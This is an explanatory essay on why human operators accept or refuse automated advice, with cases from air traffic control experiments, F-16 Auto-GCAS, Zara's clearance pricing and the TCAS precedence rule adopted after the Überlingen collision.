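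### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

Some operators may object to the machine as a source, whatever the quality of its advice. A European research project on air traffic control, called MUFASA, produced the best-known evidence for this. Borst, Westin and Hilburn (2012), in *An Investigation into the Use of Novel Conflict Detection and Resolution Automation*, described its plan for simulations that varied the level of automation, the complexity of the traffic and how closely the machine's strategy matched the controller's. The main results appeared in a paper by Hilburn, Westin and Borst (2014), *Will Controllers Accept a Machine That Thinks Like They Think?*

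Air traffic controllers first resolved simulated conflicts by hand, in which aircraft were on course to pass too close to each other. They later faced the same conflicts with a decision aid that proposed solutions. Some of the proposals were the controller's own earlier solutions, but the controllers believed that automation had produced them. They rejected 61 of these 256 proposals, or 23.8 per cent, according to *MUFASA 2*, TU Delft's page on the follow-up project.

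The controllers may have rejected their own solutions because these were attributed to automation, but the experiment doesn't show how often they would have rejected the same solutions under a colleague's name. TU Delft suggests that they may instead be inconsistent from one day to the next, or may dislike advice from anyone.

Inconsistency alone could produce a figure of this size, even if controllers had no opinion about automation. Suppose a controller has two ways of solving a conflict, uses her favourite with probability q, and rejects any proposal that differs from what she would do today. If she is shown one of her own earlier solutions, it will differ from today's choice with probability 2q(1 − q). If q is 86 per cent, she would reject about 24 per cent of her own solutions.

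The same researchers, Westin, Borst and Hilburn, ran a small follow-up with 14 Swedish controllers to separate these explanations, reported in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*. Each controller solved the same conflict four times, hidden among other traffic. Seven controllers always turned one aircraft behind the other, four always turned it in front, and three did each twice. When the solutions were classified in other ways, different controllers counted as consistent. The researchers concluded that this variability could account for the rejections in the first experiment. They also noted that the "replays" in that experiment were a mixture of exact copies and averages of several solutions, so a controller may have rejected some that she had never used in quite that form.

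In a direct test of whether the source mattered, five experienced controllers were told that some proposals came from a human controller and others from automation. They rejected only one proposal in 20, which left few rejections to compare. The high acceptance rate is also hard to interpret, because some controllers admitted accepting proposals they disagreed with. In questionnaires, the controllers rated the "human" solutions as slightly safer and closer to their own, though the solutions were identical. They seem to have mildly preferred a human source, but there is no sign that they acted on it.

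Wider research gives more support to the idea that people refuse algorithms for reasons other than accuracy when decisions have a moral side. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025) summarises work in which people rejected algorithmic input in medicine, criminal justice and military settings even when it agreed with the human decision. If so, making the system more accurate won't persuade these people to accept it.

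In two experiments, making a system easier to understand did not clearly make people more willing to use it, although managers often assume that operators reject a system because they can't see how it works. Westin and colleagues gave nine trainees two displays, one of which showed more of the surrounding traffic's constraints at a glance. The trainees found that display easier to understand, but they did not accept measurably more proposals with it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues had 280 people forecast bicycle rentals and showed some of them charts of a forecasting model's logic. Those people were only slightly more willing to use the model, and the difference could have been chance. Letting people adjust the model's predictions clearly made them more willing to use it.

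### Blame and private information

An operator who believes the system is better may still refuse it because she answers for the result. Suppose a shop's ordering program gets 10 per cent of orders wrong and its manager gets 15 per cent wrong. The shop gains if she follows the program, but head office treats a mistake she approved on the program's advice as twice as serious as one she made herself. Over 100 orders, following the program brings her 20 units of blame and ordering by hand brings her 15, so she orders by hand. She will do so whenever head office treats the program's mistakes as more than 1.5 times as serious as her own, because her error rate is 1.5 times the program's. If head office instead forgives anyone who followed the program, she has a reason to follow it even when she can see that it is wrong.

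Some evidence suggests that people do think less of professionals who use such aids. Westin and colleagues cite research by Arkes and others in which patients gave doctors lower ratings if they seemed to use a computerised diagnostic aid. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a later study in which people judged professionals more harshly for consulting an algorithm than for consulting a person. Both findings concern reputation, though, and an operator facing dismissal or a lawsuit has more at stake than a poor rating.

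An operator may also refuse because she knows something the system doesn't, as the car-parts buyers did about new products. *Understanding the Human Factors Limitations of Automated Conflict Resolution* describes interviews with controllers in Southern California about the unwritten knowledge they need in dangerous weather, and about when the mathematically best solution might be a poor one for the people who have to work with it. For instance, the shortest route could need constant watching when the controller is already busy.

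Experience can mislead operators as well as inform them. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied drivers on a large Asian ride-hailing platform that had begun to recommend where to go between passengers. Drivers followed the advice less often when it conflicted with their own experience of that place at that time, and when other drivers were doing something different.

Liu and colleagues describe drivers as averse to an algorithm designed to help them choose better locations. But the fact that drivers trust their own experience or copy other drivers doesn't by itself show which of them were wrong to refuse. A driver who has found a certain street empty every Tuesday night may know about a closed restaurant that the platform has missed, or he may have had three unlucky Tuesdays. If he copies other drivers, they may have noticed something, or they may be copying one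 another.

There may also be a conflict of interest, because the recommendations served the efficiency of the whole platform. Liu and colleagues point out that this kind of algorithm can put the system's aims at odds with the user's. Suppose, with invented figures, that 45 drivers in a city centre are competing for 40 passengers, each worth £9. A driver who stays has an eight-in-nine chance of a fare, so he earns £8 on average. If he goes to collect a £9 passenger waiting in a suburb, he spends £3 getting back and is left with £6. The platform completes 41 trips instead of 40, but he earns £2 less on average. He therefore has a reason to refuse even if he understands the algorithm accurately and has no private information.

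### Jobs and standing

Operators have a reason to resist a system that might replace them, but people also favour their own judgement when they have no job to protect. Dietvorst and colleagues noticed that people were more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves, and suggested that aversion may be stronger among those whom the algorithm threatens to replace. None of their participants had a job at risk, however, and Logg's participants showed the same difference, 88 per cent against 66, in a one-off online task. A manager therefore can't infer from this preference alone that an operator fears for her job.

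Professionals with high standing can refuse to use automated systems. When Meehl and other researchers told clinical psychologists in the 1950s that formulas predicted better than clinicians did, the psychologists reacted, in Daniel Kahneman's words, "with hostility and disbelief". Logg and colleagues point out that claims about such resistance were anecdotal for decades before anyone tested them. The anecdotes also can't show whether the psychologists objected out of wounded pride or because they sincerely believed the comparisons were unfair.

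A shop manager whose pay grade depends on her responsibility for ordering has a motive to find fault with an automated ordering program, but she is also the person best placed to notice its faults. Head office can check her list of bad orders against the sales records, so it would be foolish to dismiss the list because of her motive.

### When the organisation is the obstacle

Telephone operators, who connected calls by hand, once made up more than half of the workforce at AT&T, the largest company in the United States for most of the twentieth century. Inventors had developed mechanical switching in the 1880s, but AT&T began to automate only in the late 1910s and then took decades to finish. With so many jobs at stake, one might naturally guess that the operators' resistance caused the delay.

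*Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* attributes AT&T's delay in automating call switching to the company's own structure and costs. Switching affected nearly every other activity in the business, and a complex system of production had developed around the operators. AT&T began automating only after it had adapted both the firm and the machinery to work together. Even then, automatic switching was profitable only in larger markets, so it spread as the technology improved or the areas it served grew.

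If a grocery shop's ordering program orders fresh fish on Thursday nights but the supplier's van comes on Thursday mornings, the manager will have to override the order every week until head office changes the delivery contract. In the log, these overrides will look like stubbornness. If a shop is too small for the program to pay for itself, the manager may be right to ignore it entirely.

The AT&T history shows that slow adoption isn't proof of human reluctance, since a company can wait four decades to use an invention because using it sooner would have been unprofitable. It isn't evidence of how individual operators would have behaved if the choice had been theirs, because the company decided whether to adopt the machine.

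### Bias or evidence

The case for calling reluctance a bias is strong in experiments where people saw the track records of both the human and the algorithm, could earn more by choosing the better forecaster, and chose the worse one. It is weaker when nobody has yet compared the two. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) extends the term "algorithm aversion" to "softer" forms, in which people prefer a human in the abstract without clear evidence about who performs better. Someone who does this may be prejudiced, but a hospital does the same when it keeps its doctors in charge until a new program has passed a trial, and few people would want it to do otherwise.

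Reacting more sharply to a machine's mistakes than to one's own isn't always a bias. Suppose a manager has placed 2,000 orders and knows that about 400 were badly off, an error rate of 20 per cent. Head office tells her that an ordering program's rate is 10 per cent. She gives that claim as much weight as if she had seen the program place 20 orders and get two wrong. The program then gets five of its first ten orders wrong. Her best estimate of its error rate becomes 7 out of 30, or 23 per cent, so she now has reason to prefer her own figures. If she had made the same five mistakes in ten orders herself, her estimate of her own error rate would have risen only from 20 to 20.1 per cent. She is right to change her estimate of the program more, because she has much less evidence about it than about herself.

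An operator makes a mistake if she permanently switches off an automated system because it got several early orders wrong. If she had let it run, it might have got only ten of its first 100 orders wrong, and her estimate of its error rate would have fallen back to 10 per cent. An early run of bad luck can therefore end the trial before later orders correct her estimate.

This defence is weaker for Dietvorst's participants. They had no more experience with their own forecasts than with the model's, and most had watched the model do better on the same cases. The record covered only 10 or 15 forecasts, but it favoured the model, and many of them still decided against using it. Working operators have long experience of their own work, which justifies some caution, but they seldom see a fair count of their own errors alongside the system's.

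Researchers can easily mistake useful corrections for aversion. In the bicycle experiment, 68 of the 280 participants beat the model, and 67 of those had seen its predictions. Bohlen and colleagues therefore warn against treating every departure from the model as aversion. Some of the 67 may have been lucky, since small changes to a good forecast will occasionally improve it, but it would be odd to call people who improved on a model averse to it.

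### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts a different pattern of refusals, and an organisation can check its existing records for most of these patterns. The last column gives a change to try with a few operators first.

| Explanation | Pattern to look for | Small trial |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh judgement of errors | Adherence falls after a visible mistake, even on unrelated cases | Show operators their own errors and the system's on the same cases |
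| Rejection of the source | Operators refuse advice they would take from a colleague | Vary the name on identical advice |
| Blame | Refusals cluster where a mistake would be traced to the operator | Use closed cases, with no names attached |
| Private information | Overrides do well on a recognisable kind of case | Carry out some overrides and ignore others at random |
| Conflict of interest | Refusals cluster where following the advice costs the operator money or effort | Pay operators for that cost |
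| Jobs and standing | Resistance is strongest where the system would replace most of the role | Guarantee posts and pay at some sites |
| Organisational obstacles | Even willing operators override, for the same practical reason | Change the contract, timetable or equipment |

An organisation can test whether operators refuse advice because of its source without deceiving them. It can pick cases where an experienced colleague and the program independently arrived at the same figure, then attach one name or the other at random, so that either label is true. Before it blames the source for any refusals, it should also give operators some cases twice, a few weeks apart and without advice, to measure how often they disagree with themselves.

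Such a trial has to be larger than the follow-up with the controllers. If operators reject 24 per cent of proposals attributed to the program and would reject 12 per cent of those attributed to a colleague, the trial would need about 160 proposals of each kind for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, even if every decision were independent. Decisions by the same person tend to be similar, so in practice it would need more proposals, spread over as many operators as possible.

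Interviews are cheaper and can reveal things that no experiment was designed to find, such as the car-parts buyers' conversations with their suppliers. But an operator who fears for her job may well say that the forecasts are poor, because that is easier to tell an employer. The organisation should check her claim about the forecasts before deciding that she has some other motive.

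## Designing the system so that operators accept it

An organisation that knows why its operators refuse a system can try changing the system before compelling them to use it. The US Air Force did this with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, which takes control of an F-16 fighter from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Pilots can turn it off, so the Air Force needed them to want to leave it on.

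Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have passed out in a hard turn, lost track of which way is up or fixed their attention on a target. Such crashes account for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to US Air Force statistics cited in Lockheed Martin's *Saving the Good Guys with Auto GCAS Technology*. Lockheed Martin developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory.

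Earlier systems only warned the pilot. Niedober, Ho and colleagues describe three weaknesses of these warnings in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*. The warnings often sounded when there was no danger, so pilots turned them off. An unconscious or disoriented pilot couldn't respond to them. Even an alert pilot might misread the warning or fly the wrong escape manoeuvre. A study for the US Defense Department in 2005–06 found that fighters were flying into the ground at the same rate as before, despite numerous warning systems.

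### From the map to the manoeuvre

Auto-GCAS uses the aircraft's navigation equipment to locate the aircraft on a stored digital map of the terrain. It then compares the aircraft's projected path with the profile of the ground nearby. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, which presses the pilot into the seat with five times his normal weight. It returns control as soon as the aircraft is clear. The pilot doesn't have to do anything, but he can override the system.

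The hardest part of the design was deciding when the system should act. Fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose, and an unnecessary pull-up could interfere with a mission. For this system, a nuisance activation is a recovery that starts before the pilot thinks it necessary.

Earlier efforts had judged nuisance by height above the ground, which is a poor guide because it ignores how fast the aircraft is descending. If a system acts whenever an aircraft drops below 300 metres, it will interrupt a pilot descending gently at 10 metres a second, who is still 30 seconds from the ground and will resent the interruption. If the aircraft is diving at 200 metres a second, the system will act 1.5 seconds before impact, which is probably too late to save it.

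The engineers therefore measured time instead. In flight tests that began in 1997, pilots flew towards terrain in different conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They rated their anxiety at that moment, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. Niedober and colleagues report that pilots would accept an automatic recovery if it was aggressive, using much of the aircraft's ability to manoeuvre, and timely, starting no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which such a recovery would clear the ground.

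The harder an automatic system pulls an aircraft up to avoid the ground, the later it can start. A gentle pull-up needs more room, so it has to begin while the pilot still thinks he has everything under control, whereas a hard one can wait until after the point where an alert pilot would have pulled up himself. By then the system is no longer overriding his judgement, because a pilot who hasn't pulled up has probably lost consciousness or lost track of the ground.

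The 1.5 seconds also had to cover the system's uncertainty. Its map may be slightly wrong, its sensors may get the aircraft's position wrong, and the aircraft may climb less sharply than predicted. The system starts its recovery earlier to allow for these errors. If they had required an allowance of two seconds, the designers would have had to choose between annoying pilots and sometimes starting too late.

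### Why preventing collisions came third

The designers had already settled that conflict by ranking their three aims, as Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) explain in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*. Their first priority was that the system do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft, their second was that it not impede the mission, and only their third was that it prevent collisions with the ground.

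Putting the system's main purpose last can prevent more crashes, because a collision-avoidance system prevents nothing while it is off. In an invented example, one version acts early and would prevent 99 of every 100 crashes if always on, but pilots find it so irritating that they leave it on for only half their flights. If crashes are equally likely on all flights, it prevents about 50 in 100. A second version acts later and would prevent only 95 if always on, but pilots leave it on for 98 per cent of flights, so it prevents about 93.

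Crashes are also so rare that even a small rate of nuisance activations would make most recoveries needless, just as most of the shop's freezer alarms were false. Pilots would then have good reason to turn the system off.

Waiting leaves the system almost no time to spare if something goes wrong. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a design estimate, based on past accidents, that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these crashes. The estimate assumes that the system is on and that pilots fly as they did before.

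The work also took 30 years, from a 1984 version that used a radar altimeter and worked in only some flight conditions to entry into service in 2014. Much of that delay was unrelated to winning over pilots. The system was only a support tool for other tests until 1997, and by 1996 the Air Force had run out of money to develop it further. Koltai, Ho and colleagues report in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* that combat systems often had priority over safety systems for funding, and that some people in the Air Force believed the crashes the system was meant to prevent weeded out weak pilots. Supporters eventually presented the system as an improvement in combat as well as safety.

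### What the pilots said

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 experimental test pilots who had flown with the system. The pilots' trust depended most on the system's record of avoiding false alarms. They also valued its reliability, which they had seen for themselves. Air Combat Command counted 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 test flights without a failure. The manoeuvre was also familiar, since pilots learn to recover the same way, by levelling the wings and pulling up.

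Koltai and colleagues asked the test pilots how much automation they would accept in this system, using the ten-level scale. About two-thirds chose level 7, at which the computer acts and then informs the operator. The pilots with the least experience of Auto-GCAS chose the lowest levels. Pilots are trained to rely on themselves, yet these pilots were willing to let a machine take the controls, at least for this narrow purpose.

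The test pilots had helped to develop the system, though, and Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made them too favourable towards it. Some said it would benefit their fellow pilots but didn't mention that it might save their own lives. Pilots who think only others are at risk of flying into the ground may see little reason to leave the system on.

The pilots disagreed about two arrowheads that appear on the pilot's display when the system detects a possible collision. The arrowheads move towards each other and meet when the system takes over. Some pilots wanted them so that they could pull up before the system did. Others feared that pilots would use them to judge how low they could safely fly. Three of the 15 said that having Auto-GCAS would change how pilots fly, and one had already felt more comfortable flying lower. If many pilots flew lower because of the system, they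 would lose some of the safety that it added.

Later, 142 operational fighter pilots answered an online survey about the system. Their trust was related to their own characteristics, what they had learned about the system and the situations they used it in. Only about 12 per cent, roughly 17 pilots, had ever experienced an activation. When a system acts so rarely, most operators can't judge it from their own experience, so what they hear from others matters a great deal. Koltai and colleagues had come across rumours that the system didn't work, at a time when no aircraft fitted with it had crashed. They also found that test pilots trusted a new technology more when another pilot introduced it than when a manager or engineer did.

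### Counting the saves

Lockheed Martin credits Auto-GCAS with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Both counts are undated, and the difference may reflect when each organisation last updated its figure.

In one case that Lockheed Martin describes, a student pilot in Arizona lost consciousness during a high-speed manoeuvre. The system rolled the aircraft upright and began to pull up. The student woke during the recovery and pulled harder himself. Without the system, the aircraft would almost certainly have crashed, because nobody else was flying it.

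A count of saves leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent and any that happened because pilots had come to rely on it. To measure the system's overall effect, the Air Force would have to compare how often F-16s flew into the ground per flying hour before and after installing it. Even so, the dozen aircraft saved are strong evidence that pilots left it on often enough for it to matter. The Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the system in April 2026 (Teichmann, 2026, *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system*).

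Other organisations can ask operators when they would act and design around the answer, but they will find it harder to get the same result. Auto-GCAS can wait because there is a last moment to pull up, and a pilot who hasn't acted by then almost certainly needs help. Engineers have applied the same idea to collisions between aircraft. But a program that forecasts milk sales has no such moment to wait for. If its figure differs from the manager's, either could be right, and nobody will know which until the next day.

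### Letting people change the answer a little

Designers of systems that give advice can let people keep some control over the result. In 2018 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested this by letting people make small changes to an algorithm's forecasts. People became much more willing to use the algorithm, and their results improved. Bohlen and colleagues tested the same idea in their bicycle rental experiment, and also tested whether charts of the model's logic would help.

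One experiment varied how much control people had over a model's forecasts of bike demand. Before making 20 forecasts, one group had to choose between using the model's figures unchanged and working without them. A second group had the same choice, but those who chose the model could adjust each figure by up to 50 bikes. A third group saw every figure and could change it as much as they liked. Demand averaged 190 bikes, and everyone knew that the model was off by 80 bikes on average. More accurate forecasts earned a larger bonus.

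| What people could do | Chose the model | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the model's figures or refuse them | 51% | 128 bikes |
| Change each figure by up to 50, or refuse them | 74% | 110 bikes |
| Change each figure freely | Not asked | 100 bikes |
| Model alone | – | About 80 bikes |

People who were allowed to adjust the model's figures made more accurate forecasts on average, even though most adjustments made the figures worse. A rough calculation shows how. In the first group, 47 people accepted the model. If they were wrong by the model's usual 80 bikes, the 45 who refused it must have been wrong by about 179 on average, because the average error for the whole group was 128. In the second group, 23 people refused. If they did equally badly, the 65 who used the model and could adjust it were wrong by about 85. Small adjustments would then have added about five bikes to the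 average error, while refusing the model added about 99.

Those figures assume that refusers in both groups were equally poor forecasters, which the experiment can't confirm. But adjustment is clearly worth allowing when many people would otherwise refuse the system altogether. If an employer can simply apply the model's figures, adjustments are worth allowing only if they improve the forecasts, and in this experiment they made the average forecast worse. Sele and Chugunova (2024), whom Bohlen and colleagues cite, similarly found that including a person in an automated decision increased uptake but reduced accuracy.

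A limit on the size of changes protects against the worst of them, but it also blocks the most valuable ones. If the shop manager may change the program's order by no more than 10 litres, she can't do much damage on an ordinary day. But on the day of the street fair, she can raise the order only from 60 litres to 70, even though she knows it should be 90. A better rule would let her make larger changes if she gives a reason that head office can check later.

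### Showing people how the model works

Bohlen and colleagues expected that people who could see the model's reasoning would be more willing to use it. They therefore chose a model that was easy to draw. It adds up separate contributions from the time of day, the type of day, the temperature, the humidity, the wind and the weather:

forecast = starting value + effect of time + effect of temperature + …

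Each effect has its own chart, so a person can see, for example, how much the model adds for the evening rush hour. The charts made little difference to people's choices, as the previous section described. Of those who saw them, 64 per cent chose the model, compared with 60 per cent of those who didn't.

People who saw the charts did make slightly smaller errors at all three levels of control. Overall they were wrong by 109 bikes, compared with 116 for those who did not see them. That difference could also be due to chance, and Bohlen and colleagues calculated that a reliable test of such a small effect would need about 1,289 people rather than 280. They suggest that participants may have looked at the charts without thinking about them. The charts also described the model in general, whereas people had to decide about particular hours on particular days.

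The evidence from other experiments is mixed. Bohlen and colleagues cite work by Yeomans and others in which people were less averse to an algorithm they understood. They also cite work by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which people weren't necessarily more likely to follow a simple, open model than a complicated, hidden one.

Transparency can make a model less accurate, because a model simple enough to draw has to leave some things out. For example, a model that only adds separate effects can't represent rain mattering more at rush hour than on a Sunday afternoon. The bicycle experiment didn't measure this loss of accuracy, since everyone worked with the same model. An organisation considering a simpler model to gain acceptance should compare that model's errors with those of the best model available, because it may be giving up accuracy for little extra acceptance.

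### Zara's price cuts

A display can also change what operators try to achieve. The Spanish fashion retailer Zara introduced a program to set prices in its end-of-season clearance sales. The program raised clearance revenue by 5.8 per cent in a trial in two countries in 2008. Zara then offered it to the managers who set prices in each country, and let them overrule it. Zara expected them to follow the program willingly because it paid them in proportion to the revenue they generated.

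Zara managers often didn't follow the program's price recommendations. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) found in *Believing in Analytics* that, in the winter sales of 2010, managers followed 61 per cent of the recommendations in countries where Zara owned the shops and 46 per cent where a franchise did. When managers disagreed with the program, they usually set a lower price, often cutting a price that the program had recommended leaving alone.

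The managers were still using an older rule. They divided the remaining stock by weekly sales to see how long it would last, and cut the price if it would outlast the sale. Suppose 600 shirts priced at €20 are selling at 50 a week, with eight weeks to go. The stock would last 12 weeks, so the old rule calls for a cut. Suppose also that a price of €14 would raise sales to 70 a week.

| Price | Shirts sold in eight weeks | Shirts left | Revenue |
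|---|---|---|---|
| €20 | 400 | 200 | €8,000 |
| €14 | 560 | 40 | €7,840 |

The price cut nearly empties the shelves but earns €160 less. Managers could see unsold shirts every day, but they never saw the revenue lost through a lower price. Zara had modelled the program's screen on the old stock reports, which made this worse. In countries where Zara owned the shops, managers were 0.9 percentage points more likely to overrule the program for each additional week that the stock would last.

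In summer 2011 Zara added a score to the screen that showed clearance revenue as a share of what the stock would have earned at full price. Adherence didn't measurably change. In summer 2012 it added the manager's score from the same week a year earlier. Adherence in the franchise countries then rose by about 9.5 percentage points compared with the countries where Zara owned the shops. A score of 48 may mean little to a manager until she can compare it with last year's 52.

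This is encouraging evidence, but Zara didn't assign the changes at random. It altered every manager's screen at once, so Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca had to compare against the managers of Zara's own shops, who had helped to ask for the changes. Adherence rose by 15 points among the franchise managers who had followed the program least, and fell by nearly five among those who had followed it most. Some of that would happen without any change to the screen, because people with an unusually low or high figure in one period tend to be closer to average in the next.

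The new display required few other changes, since managers could still override the program and it kept giving the same kind of advice. But average adherence was still below 70 per cent. If the program's prices were better in most of the cases where managers overrode them, Zara was still losing revenue. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca generally treat the recommended prices as the best ones, and they note that Zara's revenue score improved between 2010 and 2013 as adherence rose. That doesn't show which overrides were mistakes. To find out, Zara would have needed a trial like the car-parts retailer's, which ignored some overrides at random.

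Last year's score is also a limited target. If the manager scores 52 this year after 48 last year, she will feel she is doing well, even if the program's prices would have earned her 56.

### Advice for people who will follow only some of it

Zara's program chose its prices as if managers would follow them all. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet have shown that the best advice can change when people will follow only part of it, because some good plans work only if people carry out every step.

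Suppose the shop's ordering program can recommend one of two plans for strawberries. The bold plan is to order a large extra batch on Thursday and cut the price on Saturday. If the manager does both, the shop earns an extra £100. If she orders the batch but doesn't cut the price, much of the fruit rots and the shop loses £80. If she cuts the price without the extra batch, she sells out early at a low price and loses £20. The cautious plan is a single step, a slightly larger order. It earns an extra £50 if she follows it and nothing extra if she doesn't.

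Call the chance that she follows any one recommendation a, and suppose that she decides on each separately. She carries out both steps of the bold plan with probability a × a, and either step alone with probability a × (1 − a). The average gain from the bold plan is therefore

100 × a² − 80 × a(1 − a) − 20 × a(1 − a) = 200a² − 100a

The average gain from the cautious plan is 50a.

| Chance of following each step | Bold plan | Cautious plan |
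|---|---|---|
| 100% | £100 | £50 |
| 80% | £48 | £40 |
| 70% | £28 | £35 |
| 50% | £0 | £25 |
| 40% | −£8 | £20 |

If the manager follows all the advice, the bold plan is twice as good as the cautious one. Below 75 per cent adherence, the cautious plan is better. Below 50 per cent, the bold plan is worse than giving no advice, even though every step of it is correct. An organisation that tests its program only assuming full adherence would choose the bold plan and might then blame the manager for the loss.

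The cautious plan still earns only £35 at 70 per cent adherence, whereas the bold plan would earn £100 if the manager followed it completely. The organisation should therefore first check whether it can combine the two steps, so that a single approval places the order and schedules the price cut. In this example, that would raise the bold plan's average gain at 70 per cent adherence from £28 to £70, without requiring the manager to agree more often.

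The calculation also assumes that her decisions to follow or reject advice are random. If she rejects the large order mainly when she knows that rain is coming, her refusals are useful, and the bold plan does better than the table indicates. She may also follow a cautious program more often because its orders look sensible to her. Once she follows more than three-quarters of them, the program should go back to recommending the bold plan. Head office therefore has to keep measuring how often she follows the program and when she is right to reject its advice.

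## Writing rules on whether human or machine prevails

When a Zara manager overruled the pricing program, she changed prices only in her own country. An override can do more harm when several machines carry out a joint plan and each operator sees only part of it. An organisation then needs a precedence rule, written in advance, on whose instruction prevails when human and machine disagree. Aviation has one for the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which gives pilots last-minute instructions for avoiding another aircraft. The rule took its present form after a 2002 collision in which two crews followed different instructions and 71 people died.

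### How two aircraft take opposite directions

TCAS works independently of air traffic control. The equipment on each aircraft sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to estimate how soon they could meet. If another aircraft gets too close, the crew first receives a traffic advisory, which is only a warning. If the danger grows, they receive a resolution advisory, a spoken and displayed instruction such as "climb", "descend" or "level off".

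When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate their instructions, and the pilots hear only the result. The first unit to choose a direction transmits its choice, and the other takes the opposite one. If both choose the same direction at the same time, a fixed rule based on the transponders' identification codes determines which unit changes.

Suppose two aircraft are at the same height and on course to collide in 25 seconds. A crew that responds takes five seconds to react, then climbs or descends at 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. If we ignore the time the aircraft needs to reach that rate, it moves 500 feet up or down in the remaining 20 seconds.

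| What the crews do | Vertical gap when they meet |
|---|---|
| Both follow TCAS | 1,000 feet |
| One follows TCAS, the other stays level | 500 feet |
| One follows TCAS, the other moves the same way | None |
| One moves on a controller's instruction, the other stays level | 500 feet |

A crew that obeys a controller is therefore safe if the other aircraft stays level, but may hit it if the other crew obeys TCAS. Neither crew can tell whether its own instruction is safe without knowing whether the other crew will obey the controller or TCAS, and they have no time to ask.

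### Japan, 2001

On 31 January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft were on course to pass too close to each other south-west of Tokyo. One was a Boeing 747 that had just left the city and the other was a DC-10 heading there. A trainee controller meant to tell the DC-10 to descend but used the 747's flight number, so the 747's captain began to descend.

TCAS then instructed the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The 747's captain kept following the controller's instruction to descend, while the DC-10's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They narrowly missed each other after the 747's captain pushed the nose down sharply. The manoeuvre threw people around the cabin and injured about 100.

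### Überlingen, 2002

Seventeen months later, international procedures were still unclear about which instruction should prevail. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 was carrying 69 people, many of them schoolchildren, from Moscow to Barcelona. A Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Their routes crossed near Überlingen in southern Germany, in airspace managed from Zurich.

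One controller was working at two stations in Zurich while his colleague rested, a practice that broke the rules but managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance had disabled the telephones and part of the collision warning equipment. At 23:29 the 757 reached 36,000 feet with the controller's permission. The Tupolev reported at the same height a minute later. The controller acknowledged the report but moved neither aircraft, and was soon busy guiding a delayed flight towards another airport.

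The conflict between instructions began 43 seconds before the collision, at about 23:34:49. Within a few seconds, the controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend and TCAS told them to climb. They descended. TCAS told the 757's crew to descend, and they did, but they couldn't tell the controller immediately because he was talking to the Tupolev. Unaware of either TCAS advisory, he repeated his instruction and told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was on their right, when it was on their left.

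The Tupolev's crew saw the 757 about eight seconds before impact but tried to climb only in the last two seconds. The aircraft collided at 23:35:32 at 34,890 feet, and everyone on both planes died.

The aircraft collided because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. If both crews had followed TCAS, the aircraft would have moved apart. The controller's instruction would probably also have worked if the 757 had stayed at 36,000 feet, because the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it.

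The Tupolev's flight manual could be read as supporting either TCAS or the controller. One passage forbade manoeuvres contrary to TCAS, while another emphasised the controller's role and described TCAS as an additional aid. The TCAS manual called the system a backup to air traffic control, which a pilot could take to mean that the controller had priority. The German investigators named this ambiguity as a cause of the accident, together with failings in Swiss air traffic control.

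Russia argued in its response to the investigators' report that the crew could not have obeyed the advisory to climb, because the controller had told them that the other aircraft was above them. This helps explain why the advisory looked wrong, but a precedence rule is needed only when the human and the machine disagree, so it has to hold in such cases.

### The rule and its exceptions

After Überlingen, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, changed its procedures so that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even when a controller tells them otherwise. There were good reasons for choosing the machine. A controller speaks to one crew at a time, may not know what TCAS has advised, and may not be on the same radio frequency as both aircraft. TCAS coordinates the two manoeuvres directly and reassesses them every second.

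*TCAS RA not Followed* (2017), a study by the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, sets out the rule's details. Pilots must respond to the first advisory within five seconds and to any later one within 2.5 seconds, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Stall, wind shear and ground proximity warnings take precedence over TCAS. Seeing the other aircraft doesn't exempt pilots from following an advisory, and they must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to it.

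Controllers also have to give way. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder issued by the international federations of controllers (IFATCA) and pilots, advises controllers to give no more instructions once a pilot reports an advisory. If a controller gives one anyway, the pilot should reply "Unable, TCAS RA". This part of the rule keeps controllers from ordering a crew to do something it must refuse.

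Some crews still obeyed the controller. In June 2011 an Airbus A319 and a small business jet came into conflict over Switzerland. The business jet's crew began to climb as TCAS instructed, but nine seconds later a controller told them to descend and they did. The Airbus was already descending on TCAS's instruction. The aircraft passed 0.6 nautical miles apart horizontally and 50 feet apart vertically. According to *TCAS RA Survey*, a summary on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, both business jet pilots were managers at their airline, and investigators found no explanation for their actions.

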